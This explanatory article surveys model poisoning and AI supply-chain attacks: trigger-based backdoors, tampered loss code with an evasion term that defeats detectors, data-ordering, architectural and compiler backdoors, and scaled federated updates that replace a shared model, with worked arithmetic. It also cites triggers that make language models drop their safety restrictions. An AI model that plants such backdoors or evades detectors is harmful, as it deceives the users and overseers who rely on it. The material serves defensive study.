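# Model poisoning and the software supply chain: how tampering reaches users and what signing can prevent

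## What is model poisoning, and where can tampering enter?

Model poisoning corrupts a machine-learning model by changing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the updates that a training system uses to compute them. It is one form of supply-chain attack on AI. A product's supply chain is the set of outside suppliers whose code and files go into it. In a supply-chain attack, someone alters one of those suppliers' parts, and everyone who builds on that part receives the change. Companies that sell AI products rarely build every part themselves. They install free packages that volunteers maintain, download models that other organisations trained, and rent the computers that run both. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this open trade in models carries significant supply-chain risks, and that attackers have already exploited some of them.

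### Weights, training and gradients

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple fixed function to the next layer. An image classifier takes pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible label. A language model takes text and outputs a probability for each possible next word fragment. Ordinary code does this arithmetic. The weights hold what the model has learned, and a large language model has billions of them.

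Training sets the weights. The developer runs examples with known right answers through the network and computes a loss, a single number that is high when the predictions are far from the right answers and low when they are close. Training is then a search for the weights Θ that make the total loss as small as possible:

$$L(\Theta) = \sum_i \ell\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here F is the network, x an example, z its correct answer and ℓ the loss on that example. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the training software reduces the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The software then moves every weight a little in the direction opposite to its gradient entry. If a weight's gradient entry is 2 and the step size (the "learning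 rate") is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02.

This procedure does not distinguish legitimate examples from planted ones. Anyone who can alter the examples, the loss calculation or the weights can change what the model does.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. The standard image example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which framed backdoors as a supply-chain problem. The researchers added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to copies of some stop-sign pictures and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They then trained a sign detector on these copies and the original set of 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary pictures it averaged 89.3% accuracy,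 against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The backdoor was not perfectly hidden, because accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a variant that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger. A customer who compared the detector's accuracy on each class with that of an untampered version might have become suspicious, but customers who pay someone else to train a model seldom have an untampered version.

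In text, the trigger can be a word or phrase. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), describes an attacker who plants a phrase during training so that any later prompt containing it gets past the model's safety restrictions. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would set it off by accident and notice.

Gu and colleagues state the attacker's aim as two conditions. The model must reach the accuracy the customer demands on the customer's own test examples, and it must answer differently from an honestly trained model on inputs that contain the trigger. Ordinary testing offers little protection because the model meets the first condition, and a customer who does not know the trigger has no reason to put it in a test.

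### Data, model and code poisoning

An attacker can plant the same backdoor in several ways, and the clearest way to sort them is by what the attacker can touch.

Data poisoning requires access only to training examples, not to the developer's computers. Many developers collect their data from the web, often from published lists of addresses. NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

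Model poisoning requires access to the weights or to the updates that change them. An attacker can download a popular model, alter it and offer the altered copy under a plausible name. Tampering can also enter through federated learning, in which participants jointly train a model by keeping their data and sending a server only their proposed changes to the shared weights. A dishonest participant can send any changes that serve the attack.

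Code poisoning tampers with the software that trains, compiles or runs a model. In their review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) rank it as the attack that requires the least from the attacker, who doesn't need to see the victim's training data or model design. They also expect it to reach the most victims, because many developers use the same few frameworks.

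A single attacker may have all of these openings. In *BadNets*, the attacker is a company the customer has hired to train the model, and it can add training examples, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand.

Published usage is less consistent than this, even within one document. In its opening classification, NIST describes model poisoning as an attack in which the adversary "controls the model and its parameters". Its glossary defines the term as "modifying the training process itself", which would also cover tampered training code. Elsewhere NIST treats control of source code as a distinct capability, but it has no separate term for code poisoning.

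The EU's AI Act defines model poisoning differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, makers of high-risk AI systems must, where appropriate, guard against attempts to manipulate the training data or "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". NIST treats a malicious update in federated learning as a central example of model poisoning, but on a plain reading the Act's term excludes it because the update is not a pre-trained component. If an attacker poisons a base model's training data and a second company builds on that model, the second company faces model poisoning under the Act, even though the attacker changed only data, because the corrupted component was already trained when the company received it.

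The Act's usage is likely to spread, since the draft European standard *prEN 18282*, on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, repeats it. The obligation has not started yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The narrower sense (altered weights or updates) is more useful for planning a defence because it identifies what to protect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, make a similar complaint about the word "poisoning" on its own, which writers now apply to training data, the documents a chatbot looks up, and even its stored memories.

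### Two kinds of harm

Tampering can do damage in two ways, which need different defences. It can make the model behave wrongly, for example by misreading a sign, recommending insecure code or dropping its refusals. It can also make a file or package run hostile code on somebody's computer. In that case the model's answers may still be good while the attacker copies passwords from the machine that runs it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports that a tampered release of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models, stole cloud credentials in this way early in 2026.

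The Hacker News (2026), reporting on research at Microsoft, divides tampering with language models into tampering with weights and tampering with code. Knowing which part an attacker altered isn't enough to tell whether the result will be a misbehaving model or a break-in. Altered training code can produce a model that misbehaves and do nothing else to the computer, while a file that people download for its weights can, in some formats, also carry instructions that the computer executes on opening it.

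### The chain behind a support chatbot

Suppose a furniture retailer has a support chatbot on its website. The retailer downloaded a language model from a model hub, a public service that distributes trained models, and fine-tuned it by training it a little further on old customer conversations. It then put the fine-tuned model into an application that can look up orders and issue refunds. The original model's developer had trained it with an open-source framework that relied on other people's packages.

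| Link | Who controls it | What could be altered |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of the training framework | The framework's maintainers | The loss calculation, the random number generator, or any other part of training |
| Dependencies (packages the framework needs) | Many separate maintainers | Code that runs when a developer installs or uses the package |
| Build pipeline (the system that turns source code into a published release) | The framework project and the company that hosts its automation | The release, while the public source code stays clean |
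| Training | The model developer, its cloud provider, and whoever wrote the training data | Examples, labels and settings |
| Weights | The model developer and anyone who can write to its storage | The numbers themselves |
| Model hub | The hub's operator and the holder of the account that uploads the model | The file on offer and its description |
| Fine-tuning | The retailer and whoever supplied the conversations | The new examples and the weights they produce |
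| Application | The retailer and its own package suppliers | The chatbot's instructions, the documents it consults and the tools it can use |
| User | The customer | Only the messages the customer types |

The row for dependencies covers many suppliers. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems. Those projects name 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Including those packages' own dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, and the retailer chose almost none of these packages.

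The same researchers distinguish the parts that people can understand by reading from those they cannot. A reviewer can read a training script and work out what it does, but weights are long lists of numbers whose effect shows only when the model runs. A careful reader could therefore find a hostile line in the framework, while a backdoor in the weights may leave nothing readable in the file that the retailer downloads.

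A backdoor can survive fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining their backdoored American sign detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs, keeping its early layers and replacing the last three. On Swedish signs with the trigger, the new detector scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for one built from a model without the backdoor. This modest gap widened when the researchers edited the weights directly, multiplying by 20 the ones that fed the neurons responding to the trigger. Accuracy on triggered signs then dropped to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%. The 25% loss of accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from this amplified version. Later work has extended the finding to language models, and NIST cites backdoors that survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

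At the application link, the harm a wrong answer can do depends on what the retailer lets the chatbot do. If the chatbot can only write text, a triggered backdoor produces an odd reply, but if it can also issue refunds, an attacker can pose as a customer, type the trigger and collect one. An honest customer sees only the chat window and can't check any earlier link.

Accidents can enter along the same chain. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which presents research on finding backdoors in models with public weights, warns that unintended pipeline faults, as well as attacks, could produce a model that seems normal in most cases but behaves differently under specific conditions.

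### Hashes and signatures

The retailer can use a hash to check what it has downloaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the developer publishes the hash of the original, the retailer can compare it with the hash of its own copy. This check offers no protection against an attacker who can replace the published hash along with the file.

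A digital signature is a value that the developer makes with a private key, a secret number only the developer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved the file and that the file has not changed since. The retailer still has to know whose key it is. Certificates and public logs of signing events address this problem.

*BadNets* contains an early look at how people used such checks. Gu and colleagues studied how models reach their users, a route they called the "model supply chain", by examining the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of ready-trained models. They found that 22 of the Zoo's model pages listed no hash. The hash listed for one popular model did not match its file, and although the model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the model's author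 had replaced the file and forgotten to update the page. They recommended that repositories require digital signatures for models. The study is now dated, since the Zoo held 39 models, mostly for recognising images, and Hugging Face has since become the main place to download models.

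## How can altered training code plant a backdoor?

A developer can collect its own data, train on its own locked-down computers and still produce a backdoored model, because other people wrote most of its training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker needs to alter only the part of that code that calculates the loss. The attacker writes the code in advance and gets it into a repository that the developer uses. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker does need a rough idea of what the model is for, because white pixels, for instance, make a poor trigger in photographs of the Arctic.

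### A loss with two aims

Whoever controls the loss controls what the model learns. The altered code first calculates the ordinary loss on a batch of examples. It then copies examples from the batch, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's label and calculates a second loss on them. It returns a weighted sum:

$$\ell_{blind} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*} + \alpha_2\,\ell_{ev}$$

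Here ℓ_m is the main-task loss and ℓ_m* is the backdoor loss. The optional evasion loss, ℓ_ev, is high when the model shows signs that a known backdoor detector checks for. The α coefficients set how much each loss counts. The rest of the training software minimizes the sum as it would any other loss. The attack doesn't change the stored training data, so inspecting that data won't reveal the backdoor.

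The coefficients are hard to choose because the two tasks can conflict. A picture of a dog with the trigger on it should be labeled "dog" for the main task and, say, "hen" for the backdoor task. If the backdoor's coefficient is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy drops and the developer may notice. An attacker who runs the training can try several values, but a blind attacker gets one attempt on unknown data, and the best balance may change during training.

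Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had their code choose the coefficients during training, with an existing technique called the multiple gradient descent algorithm. It calculates a separate gradient for each loss, then picks the coefficients that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i \nabla \ell_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,\ \ \alpha_i \ge 0$$

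For example, a model with only two weights might have a main-task gradient of (1, 0) and a backdoor gradient of (0, 2). If the main task gets coefficient a and the backdoor gets 1 − a, the combined gradient is (a, 2(1 − a)). Its squared length, a² + 4(1 − a)², is smallest at a = 0.8, so the coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2 and the combined gradient is (0.8, 0.4). When the weights move against this gradient, the rate at which each loss falls is found by multiplying the combined gradient entry by entry with that loss's own gradient and adding the results. This gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.8 for the main task and 0.8 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the backdoor. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers each loss by about 0.008.

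Equal coefficients would also have lowered both losses here, though the backdoor loss would have fallen four times as fast. They can fail when the gradients conflict. If the main gradient is still (1, 0) but the backdoor gradient is (−2, 1), equal coefficients give (−0.5, 0.5), and a step against that raises the main-task loss. The shortest combination has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and equals (0.1, 0.3), which still lowers both losses, though slowly. In general, a small enough step against the shortest combination lowers every loss, unless that combination is zero. In that case, no direction lowers all of them at once, to a first approximation.

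The automatic method helped less in testing than one might expect from this argument. The test model reads two-digit numbers and has two backdoors. With equal fixed coefficients, it scored 94.5% on the main task and 94.0% and 93.1% on the backdoors. With the automatic method, it scored 96.0%, 95.5% and 95.2%, so a crude guess at the coefficients would have served an attacker nearly as well on this task. The paper's text puts the main-task gain at 3% or more, but its table shows 1.6 points.

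### What the attack achieved

The researchers tried the attack on four kinds of model. The first three rows below use ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy without the backdoor, then with it.

| Main task | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label ImageNet photographs (trained from scratch) | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
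| Label ImageNet photographs (fine-tuned) | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Label ImageNet photographs (fine-tuned) | A toy figure in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Two pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 10% → 95% (add), 1% → 95% (multiply) |
| Count the faces in a photograph | One pixel | Identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
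| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Main-task accuracy falls by at most 0.4 points, which a developer would probably attribute to chance. The backdoor in *BadNets* lowered accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs by more than five points.

The face-counting model has five possible outputs, from "1" to "5 or more". When the trigger pixel is off, the same five outputs instead encode which of four chosen people is in the picture, or that none of them is. Someone who can see only a published headcount could use this to track a person. The backdoor's 62% accuracy is modest, and unlike the others, it requires the attack code to identify who appears in each training picture, either from the picture's metadata or by running its own face classifier.

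The attacker doesn't have to change the input to the review classifier. Any reviewer who mentions Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films, sets off the backdoor by accident, even in a negative review. The researchers point out that toxic comment filters and software that screens job applications are vulnerable to the same attack.

The extra calculations take time and memory. Each attacked batch needs one more forward pass through the model (calculating its outputs) and two more backward passes (calculating gradients). The code can reduce this overhead by attacking only near the end of training, or by attacking fewer batches. In one test on the review classifier, it altered half the examples in 10% of the batches, or 5% of all examples. Main-task accuracy then ranged from 90.4% to 91.2%, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without an attack. A developer could notice a slow run only by knowing how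 long it should have taken, which depends on the hardware and the batch size.

### Detectors and proposed remedies

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov sorted the defences of the time into three families and tested a picture-labelling model against one from each. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes a model give the same answer for every picture, and treats an unusually small patch as a sign of a backdoor. SentiNet finds the region of a picture that most influenced the answer, and checks whether pasting that region onto other pictures produces the same answer. Gradient shaping limits how far unusual examples can move the weights, and adds noise.

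The evasion loss defeated the first two defences by training the model not to show the signs they detect. The attack needed no special changes to defeat gradient shaping, which works by suppressing rare examples, because the altered code put the backdoor loss into every batch. Backdoor accuracy stayed above 99% against all three defences, while main-task accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points. The paper concludes that the attack can evade any known defence, which is a broad claim to base on tests of one detector per family and a single pixel-pattern trigger. Its other objection to these detectors seems stronger to me than the tests.

 

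People run such detectors when they distrust their data or their supplier, so a developer who trains on its own trusted data has little reason to run them.

The researchers proposed two remedies. One is certified robustness, a family of training methods which guarantee that changing an input by less than a set amount cannot alter the model's answer. This covers a trigger of a few pixels, but not one that is a toy in the scene or a name in a review. The other is to check the computational graph, the record of operations that training software keeps to calculate gradients. An extra loss needs an extra pass through the model, which adds operations to the graph. An expert would build and sign a correct graph once, and the software would compare its own graph with that one at every training step, since the attack may act on only some steps. The check works only if the attacker can change only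 the loss code and the expert's graph was free of tampering.

### Whether anyone tests the loss

A careful reader could find the altered code because it is ordinary source code, but automated tests were much less likely to catch it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three popular repositories, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, and found that their tests checked only the shape of the loss (its dimensions), so a loss with the right shape but the wrong value would pass.

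An honest mistake later showed how long a wrong loss can go unnoticed. To save memory, developers often split a large batch into pieces and combine the results, which should give the same loss as the whole batch. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the Transformers library took the average loss of each piece and then averaged those figures, when it should have divided the total loss by the total number of tokens (word fragments). If one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 90 tokens with an average of 1, the correct loss is 1.1, but the library's method gives 1.5. Outsiders reported the error, and the company fixed it within a day but acknowledged that it had been there "for some time". Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) dates the first report of the problem to 2021.

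Testing in Transformers has since improved. According to Hugging Face's *Writing model tests*, the library's guide for contributors in 2026, the standard tests for text-generating models now include a short training run that checks whether a tiny model can memorize a small batch. The code change that introduced these runs, transformers' *test ci training for text model only*, also lists checks on gradient size and the trained model's generated text. The standard tests for models that handle images or audio alongside text omit the training run, and for models adapted to a specific task, the guide still tells contributors to check output shapes.

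These tests would catch code that stops a model from learning. A model with a blind backdoor still performs well on its main task, and the attack code can activate only near the end of training, so a short run on a tiny model would probably miss it. Human review of changes to the loss code is therefore still the main protection.

Retraining on clean data does not remove the backdoor if the developer keeps the altered code, because the original data was already clean. The developer has to repair the code and then retrain from random weights. Whether that is enough for other kinds of tampering depends on which part of the learning system contains the backdoor.

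### The order of the data

Training software normally serves examples in small, random batches and updates the weights after each one. The order affects the result because each gradient depends on the weights left by the previous step. Suppose a model has a single weight, starting at 0, and two training examples. The first example's gradient equals the weight, which pulls it towards 0. The second's equals the weight minus 1, which pulls it towards 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, serving the first example and then the second leaves the weight at 0.5, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.25.

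Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, used this dependence to plant backdoors with nothing but genuine, correctly labelled examples. Their code calculates the gradient that a batch of poisoned pictures would produce. It then tries random batches of genuine pictures until it finds one with a similar gradient:

$$\nabla L(X_{genuine}) \approx \nabla L(X_{poisoned})$$

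When the model trains on the genuine batch, its weights change almost as they would if it had trained on the poisoned one. Although the method is called "ordering", the backdoor version also repeats some pictures and leaves others out, so a log of every example served to the model might expose it.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With a flag-like trigger pattern across the whole picture, the model gave the attacker's label 91% of the time if the attacker could read its losses, and 68% if the attacker had to rely on a stand-in model trained alongside it. These are the best results from three batch sizes, and they varied widely with the target class. With a trigger of nine white lines, the best results were 34% and 18%. By comparison, altered pictures achieved more than 99%, and chance is about 10%.

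The method is weaker than an attack on the loss, but the tampering can be in the operating system, the disk or the storage manager, further from anything a machine-learning team would review. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

This backdoor ends up in the weights, so retraining from random weights with an unaltered sampler should remove it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) group data ordering with the other attacks on weights and argue that discarding the weights removes the backdoor. Their retraining experiments confirmed this for poisoned data and hand-edited weights, but did not include data ordering.

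### The architecture

Bober-Irizar and colleagues put a backdoor in a network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them, so that retraining would not remove it. Developers often copy an architecture from a public repository and train it on their own data. The altered architecture has an extra connection that carries the original image directly to a late layer. Fixed operations along this connection detect a tiny checkerboard of black and white pixels. They add almost nothing to the late layer unless the checkerboard is present, in which case they add values large enough to overwhelm the rest of the calculation. These operations have no trainable weights, so training does not change them.

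To test this, the researchers trained backdoored models on CIFAR-10. They then reset every weight to a random value, as a cautious customer might, and retrained each model to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. This removed the backdoors from poisoned data and hand-edited weights. The architectural backdoor still cut accuracy on triggered faces to the level of random guessing, about an eighth of its normal value, and in one example the model labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. The architectural backdoor also modestly reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures.

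They also tried fine-tuning, which starts from the attacker's weights. A model for German traffic signs gradually lost a poisoned-data backdoor as it trained on Belgian signs, and lost a hand-edited one after a single pass through the data. Gu and colleagues had found that part of their backdoor's effect survived similar retraining on Swedish signs, but they retrained only the last three layers. Fine-tuning therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor in the weights, and it had no effect on the architectural backdoor.

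The attack makes the model give wrong answers, but the attacker cannot choose those answers without a more elaborate design. It also needs an unbroken path from the input to the output with no trainable weights on it, since training could otherwise cancel the signal. A reviewer can look for such a path, although this is harder when software has designed the architecture and the wiring is already irregular. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that backdoors in a network's operators (its basic mathematical functions) also survived full retraining. It adds that no mainstream benchmark contains detailed, labelled examples of structural backdoors, which makes it hard to compare claims about how well tools detect them.

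### The compiler

A compiler translates the source code that people write into machine code. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained how to hide a backdoor in a compiler. The altered compiler recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the machine code it produces. It also recognises its own source code and adds both alterations to any new copy of the compiler. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source, because anyone who compiles the clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect people who rely on tools they did not build.

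Machine learning has its own compilers, which turn a trained model into fast machine code for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered one of these, TVM, so that every model it compiles includes a trigger detector and gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. The backdoor worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. The change was in TVM's source code, and the researchers did not reproduce Thompson's second step, in which the compiler reinfects itself, so reading the source line by line would reveal it. A customer who receives only a ready-made compiler or an already compiled model cannot check for the backdoor this way.

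The triggers are hard to find by testing. One text trigger is a particular sequence of gaps between uses of the word "and". With seven gaps of up to nine tokens each, there are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible sequences, and the chosen one appears nowhere in Wikipedia. A defender who knew the scheme could try them all by computer. The image trigger is a barely visible pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with three colour values each, which has 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, too many for any computer to search.

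The backdoor is also hard to find by inspecting the compiled model. In a compiled language model, it added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, and Clifford and colleagues judged that only someone who already knew the attack could find it. Running each input twice, once with a little random noise, could reveal this trigger, but it doubles the computation and would miss a sturdier trigger that still works with the noise. The researchers advise users of safety-critical models to refuse precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify.

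Retraining on clean data does not remove this backdoor, because it was never in the weights. The compiler adds it again when the developer compiles the retrained model. To remove it, the developer needs to recompile the model with a compiler they have reason to trust.

Compiling a model can activate a backdoor even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, while adding the two 0.4s first gives 1,001. Compilers reorder calculations for speed, so the compiled model's outputs differ very slightly from the original's. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models that magnify this difference when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors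 found nothing unusual. After compilation with unmodified commercial compilers, the trigger worked on 96.6% to 100% of the pictures containing it, while the models' answers to ordinary pictures almost never changed.

This attack alters the weights, so retraining from random weights should remove the tampering. A customer who keeps the downloaded weights needs to test both the original and compiled models for backdoors.

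Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. In 31 of them, they found input features that changed the model's answer after compilation, with no sign that anyone had planted them. These features are weaker than a deliberate backdoor because the search began with inputs on which the model's top two answers were almost tied.

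## How can one participant's update take over a shared model?

In federated learning, an attacker can be one of the trainers and doesn't need to alter the loss code or compiler that the model's developer runs. Companies train this way when the data is too private or too scattered to collect in one place. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts and Google, lists three examples: Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at WeBank. Each participant, such as a phone or a bank, keeps its data to itself, so the server can't check that the participant trained honestly.

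### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server picks m of the n participants at random and sends them the current model, G. Each one trains it briefly, which gives a local model L, and sends back a participant update, the difference L − G. The server adds up the differences, scales the total and adds it to the old model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write this as:

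$$G_{new} = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G)$$

The global learning rate η sets how far the model moves in each round. If η equals n/m, the new model is the plain average of the local models, and a smaller η moves the model only part of the way toward that average.

Suppose a model has one weight, currently 0.50. Ten participants take part in every round, and η is 1, so each participant's change counts for a tenth. An attacker trains a backdoored model in which the weight is 0.80 and submits it. If the other nine submit the weight unchanged, the new weight is (9 × 0.50 + 0.80) / 10 = 0.53. Averaging removes nine tenths of the attacker's change, and honest training in later rounds tends to erase the rest.

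### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues got around this dilution by multiplying the change before sending it. Let X be the backdoored model that the attacker wants the server to end up with, and L_a the model that the attacker submits. Putting X in place of the new model gives:

$$X = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\Big[(L_a - G) + \sum_{others}(L_i - G)\Big]$$

Solving for L_a gives:

$$L_a = G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) - \sum_{others}(L_i - G)$$

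The attacker can't see the last term. Late in training, however, the honest changes are small and point in different directions, so they mostly cancel out and the attacker can ignore them:

$$L_a \approx G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G)$$

The attacker therefore multiplies its change by n/η, which is 10 in the example. The desired change of 0.30 becomes 3.00, so the attacker submits a weight of 3.50. The average is then (9 × 0.50 + 3.50) / 10 = 0.80, the value the attacker wanted.

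If the nine honest participants had each raised the weight by 0.01, the result would have been 0.809, still close to the attacker's target. Early in training, the honest changes are larger and tend to go in the same direction, so the result lands further from the target and later rounds overwrite the backdoor sooner. The attacker doesn't need to know n and η exactly, because smaller scaling factors also produced high backdoor accuracy in the paper's tests.

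A submission of 3.50 among nine of 0.50 would be easy to spot if the server received each one separately. But a participant's update can reveal its private data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server only the combined total. The server's operator then cannot see that one update was ten times too large, or who sent it.

### The experiments of 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two small models. The first had 2.7 million weights and classified CIFAR-10 pictures. The server picked 10 of the 100 participants per round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. The second model had 10 million weights and predicted the next word in Reddit posts. The server picked 100 of the 83,293 participants per round. The attacker wanted a chosen word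 to follow a chosen phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Ordinary inputs triggered both backdoors, as with the "Ed Wood" backdoor. The multiplication factor was about 100 in both tasks.

One attacker, picked for a single round, multiplied its update and immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. When the attacker used only poisoned data, it failed to plant the backdoor.

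The backdoors then faded at different speeds. The backdoor for green cars, which resembled the honest participants' pictures more than striped walls did, faded faster than the one for striped walls. In the word model, even a weak backdoor built on a common phrase still worked more than 20 rounds later. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early soon disappeared, while those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time.

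An attacker who controls several participants gets picked more often and can renew the backdoor. In the picture task, controlling 1% of participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. In the word task, controlling 0.01% of participants, or about eight, gave an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. To match this, data poisoning would need 400 participants (about 0.5%) according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% (about 2,000) according to its results section. Either figure is far more than the eight or so needed when the attacker multiplies the update.

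In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues developed a similar attack called explicit boosting. The attacker trains only on the inputs it wants the model to get wrong, then multiplies the resulting update so that it outweighs the honest participants' updates. In the main test, one of ten participants was an attacker, and it multiplied its update by 10 to make a clothing classifier label one particular sandal as a sneaker. After the third round, the shared model gave the wrong label with high confidence, but it still learned the rest of the task. The method also worked on a model that predicts income from census data.

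Plain boosting was easy to notice. The attacker's model scored much worse than the shared model on ordinary pictures, and its update had visibly different statistics, so the researchers had to add terms to the attacker's loss to hide the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also objected that boosted changes fade quickly, so the attacker must take part in every round, as it did in the main test.

Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, so their measurements are outdated. The arithmetic still applies wherever a server takes a plain average of participants' updates.

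### How many participants can an attacker control?

Later studies often gave the attacker control of far more participants. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, assumed by default that half of the participants picked in each round were malicious. Even then, the backdoor became less reliable as the data differed more from one participant to the next, as it does among real users. The attacker could restore much of the backdoor's reliability by saving its poisoned examples for the end of its local training.

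Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that an attacker could not realistically control a large share of participants, such as 25%, in a large consumer service. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. To alter updates directly, the attacker has to break into each phone and avoid detection, and the researchers estimated that an attacker could realistically do this to at most 0.01% of participants. Their limit for data poisoning, which needs no break-in, was 0.1%. Even 0.01% of Gboard installations would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at their estimate of $25 for a cheap handset.

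They found plain averaging "highly robust" at these shares, which seems generous to me. With 0.01% of participants altering their updates, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters and from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10. The results also don't measure resistance to backdoors, because these attacks were designed to lower overall accuracy. The word-prediction backdoor of 2018 needed about 0.01% of participants, which is right at the proposed ceiling. The objection is therefore strong against studies that assume shares of 20% or 50%, but much weaker against model replacement.

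The ceiling also holds only if the service can keep out fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares the cost of adding fake participants with the cost of hijacking real ones, in a system of about 3,400 participants whose server limits the size of each update. Adding 179 fake participants cost $179 and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while hijacking 170 real ones cost $17,000 and lowered it by 3.0 points. For $1,458, an attacker could make 30% of all participants fake and lower accuracy by 17 points. The share of participants an attacker can control therefore depends mostly on how the service admits participants.

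### Joint fine-tuning of language models

Groups of organisations can also fine-tune a language model together. Usually each one trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and the server averages the adapters. With ten participants instead of a billion, a single attacker contributes 10% of the average.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) shows how far dilution protects such a group. The ten participants were all honest, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples. When one participant in ten had such data, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time on models with 7 billion weights. When four did, it worked more than 60% of the time. The affected participants' updates all pushed the model in the same direction, so averaging no longer cancelled them out, even though nobody had multiplied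 their update.

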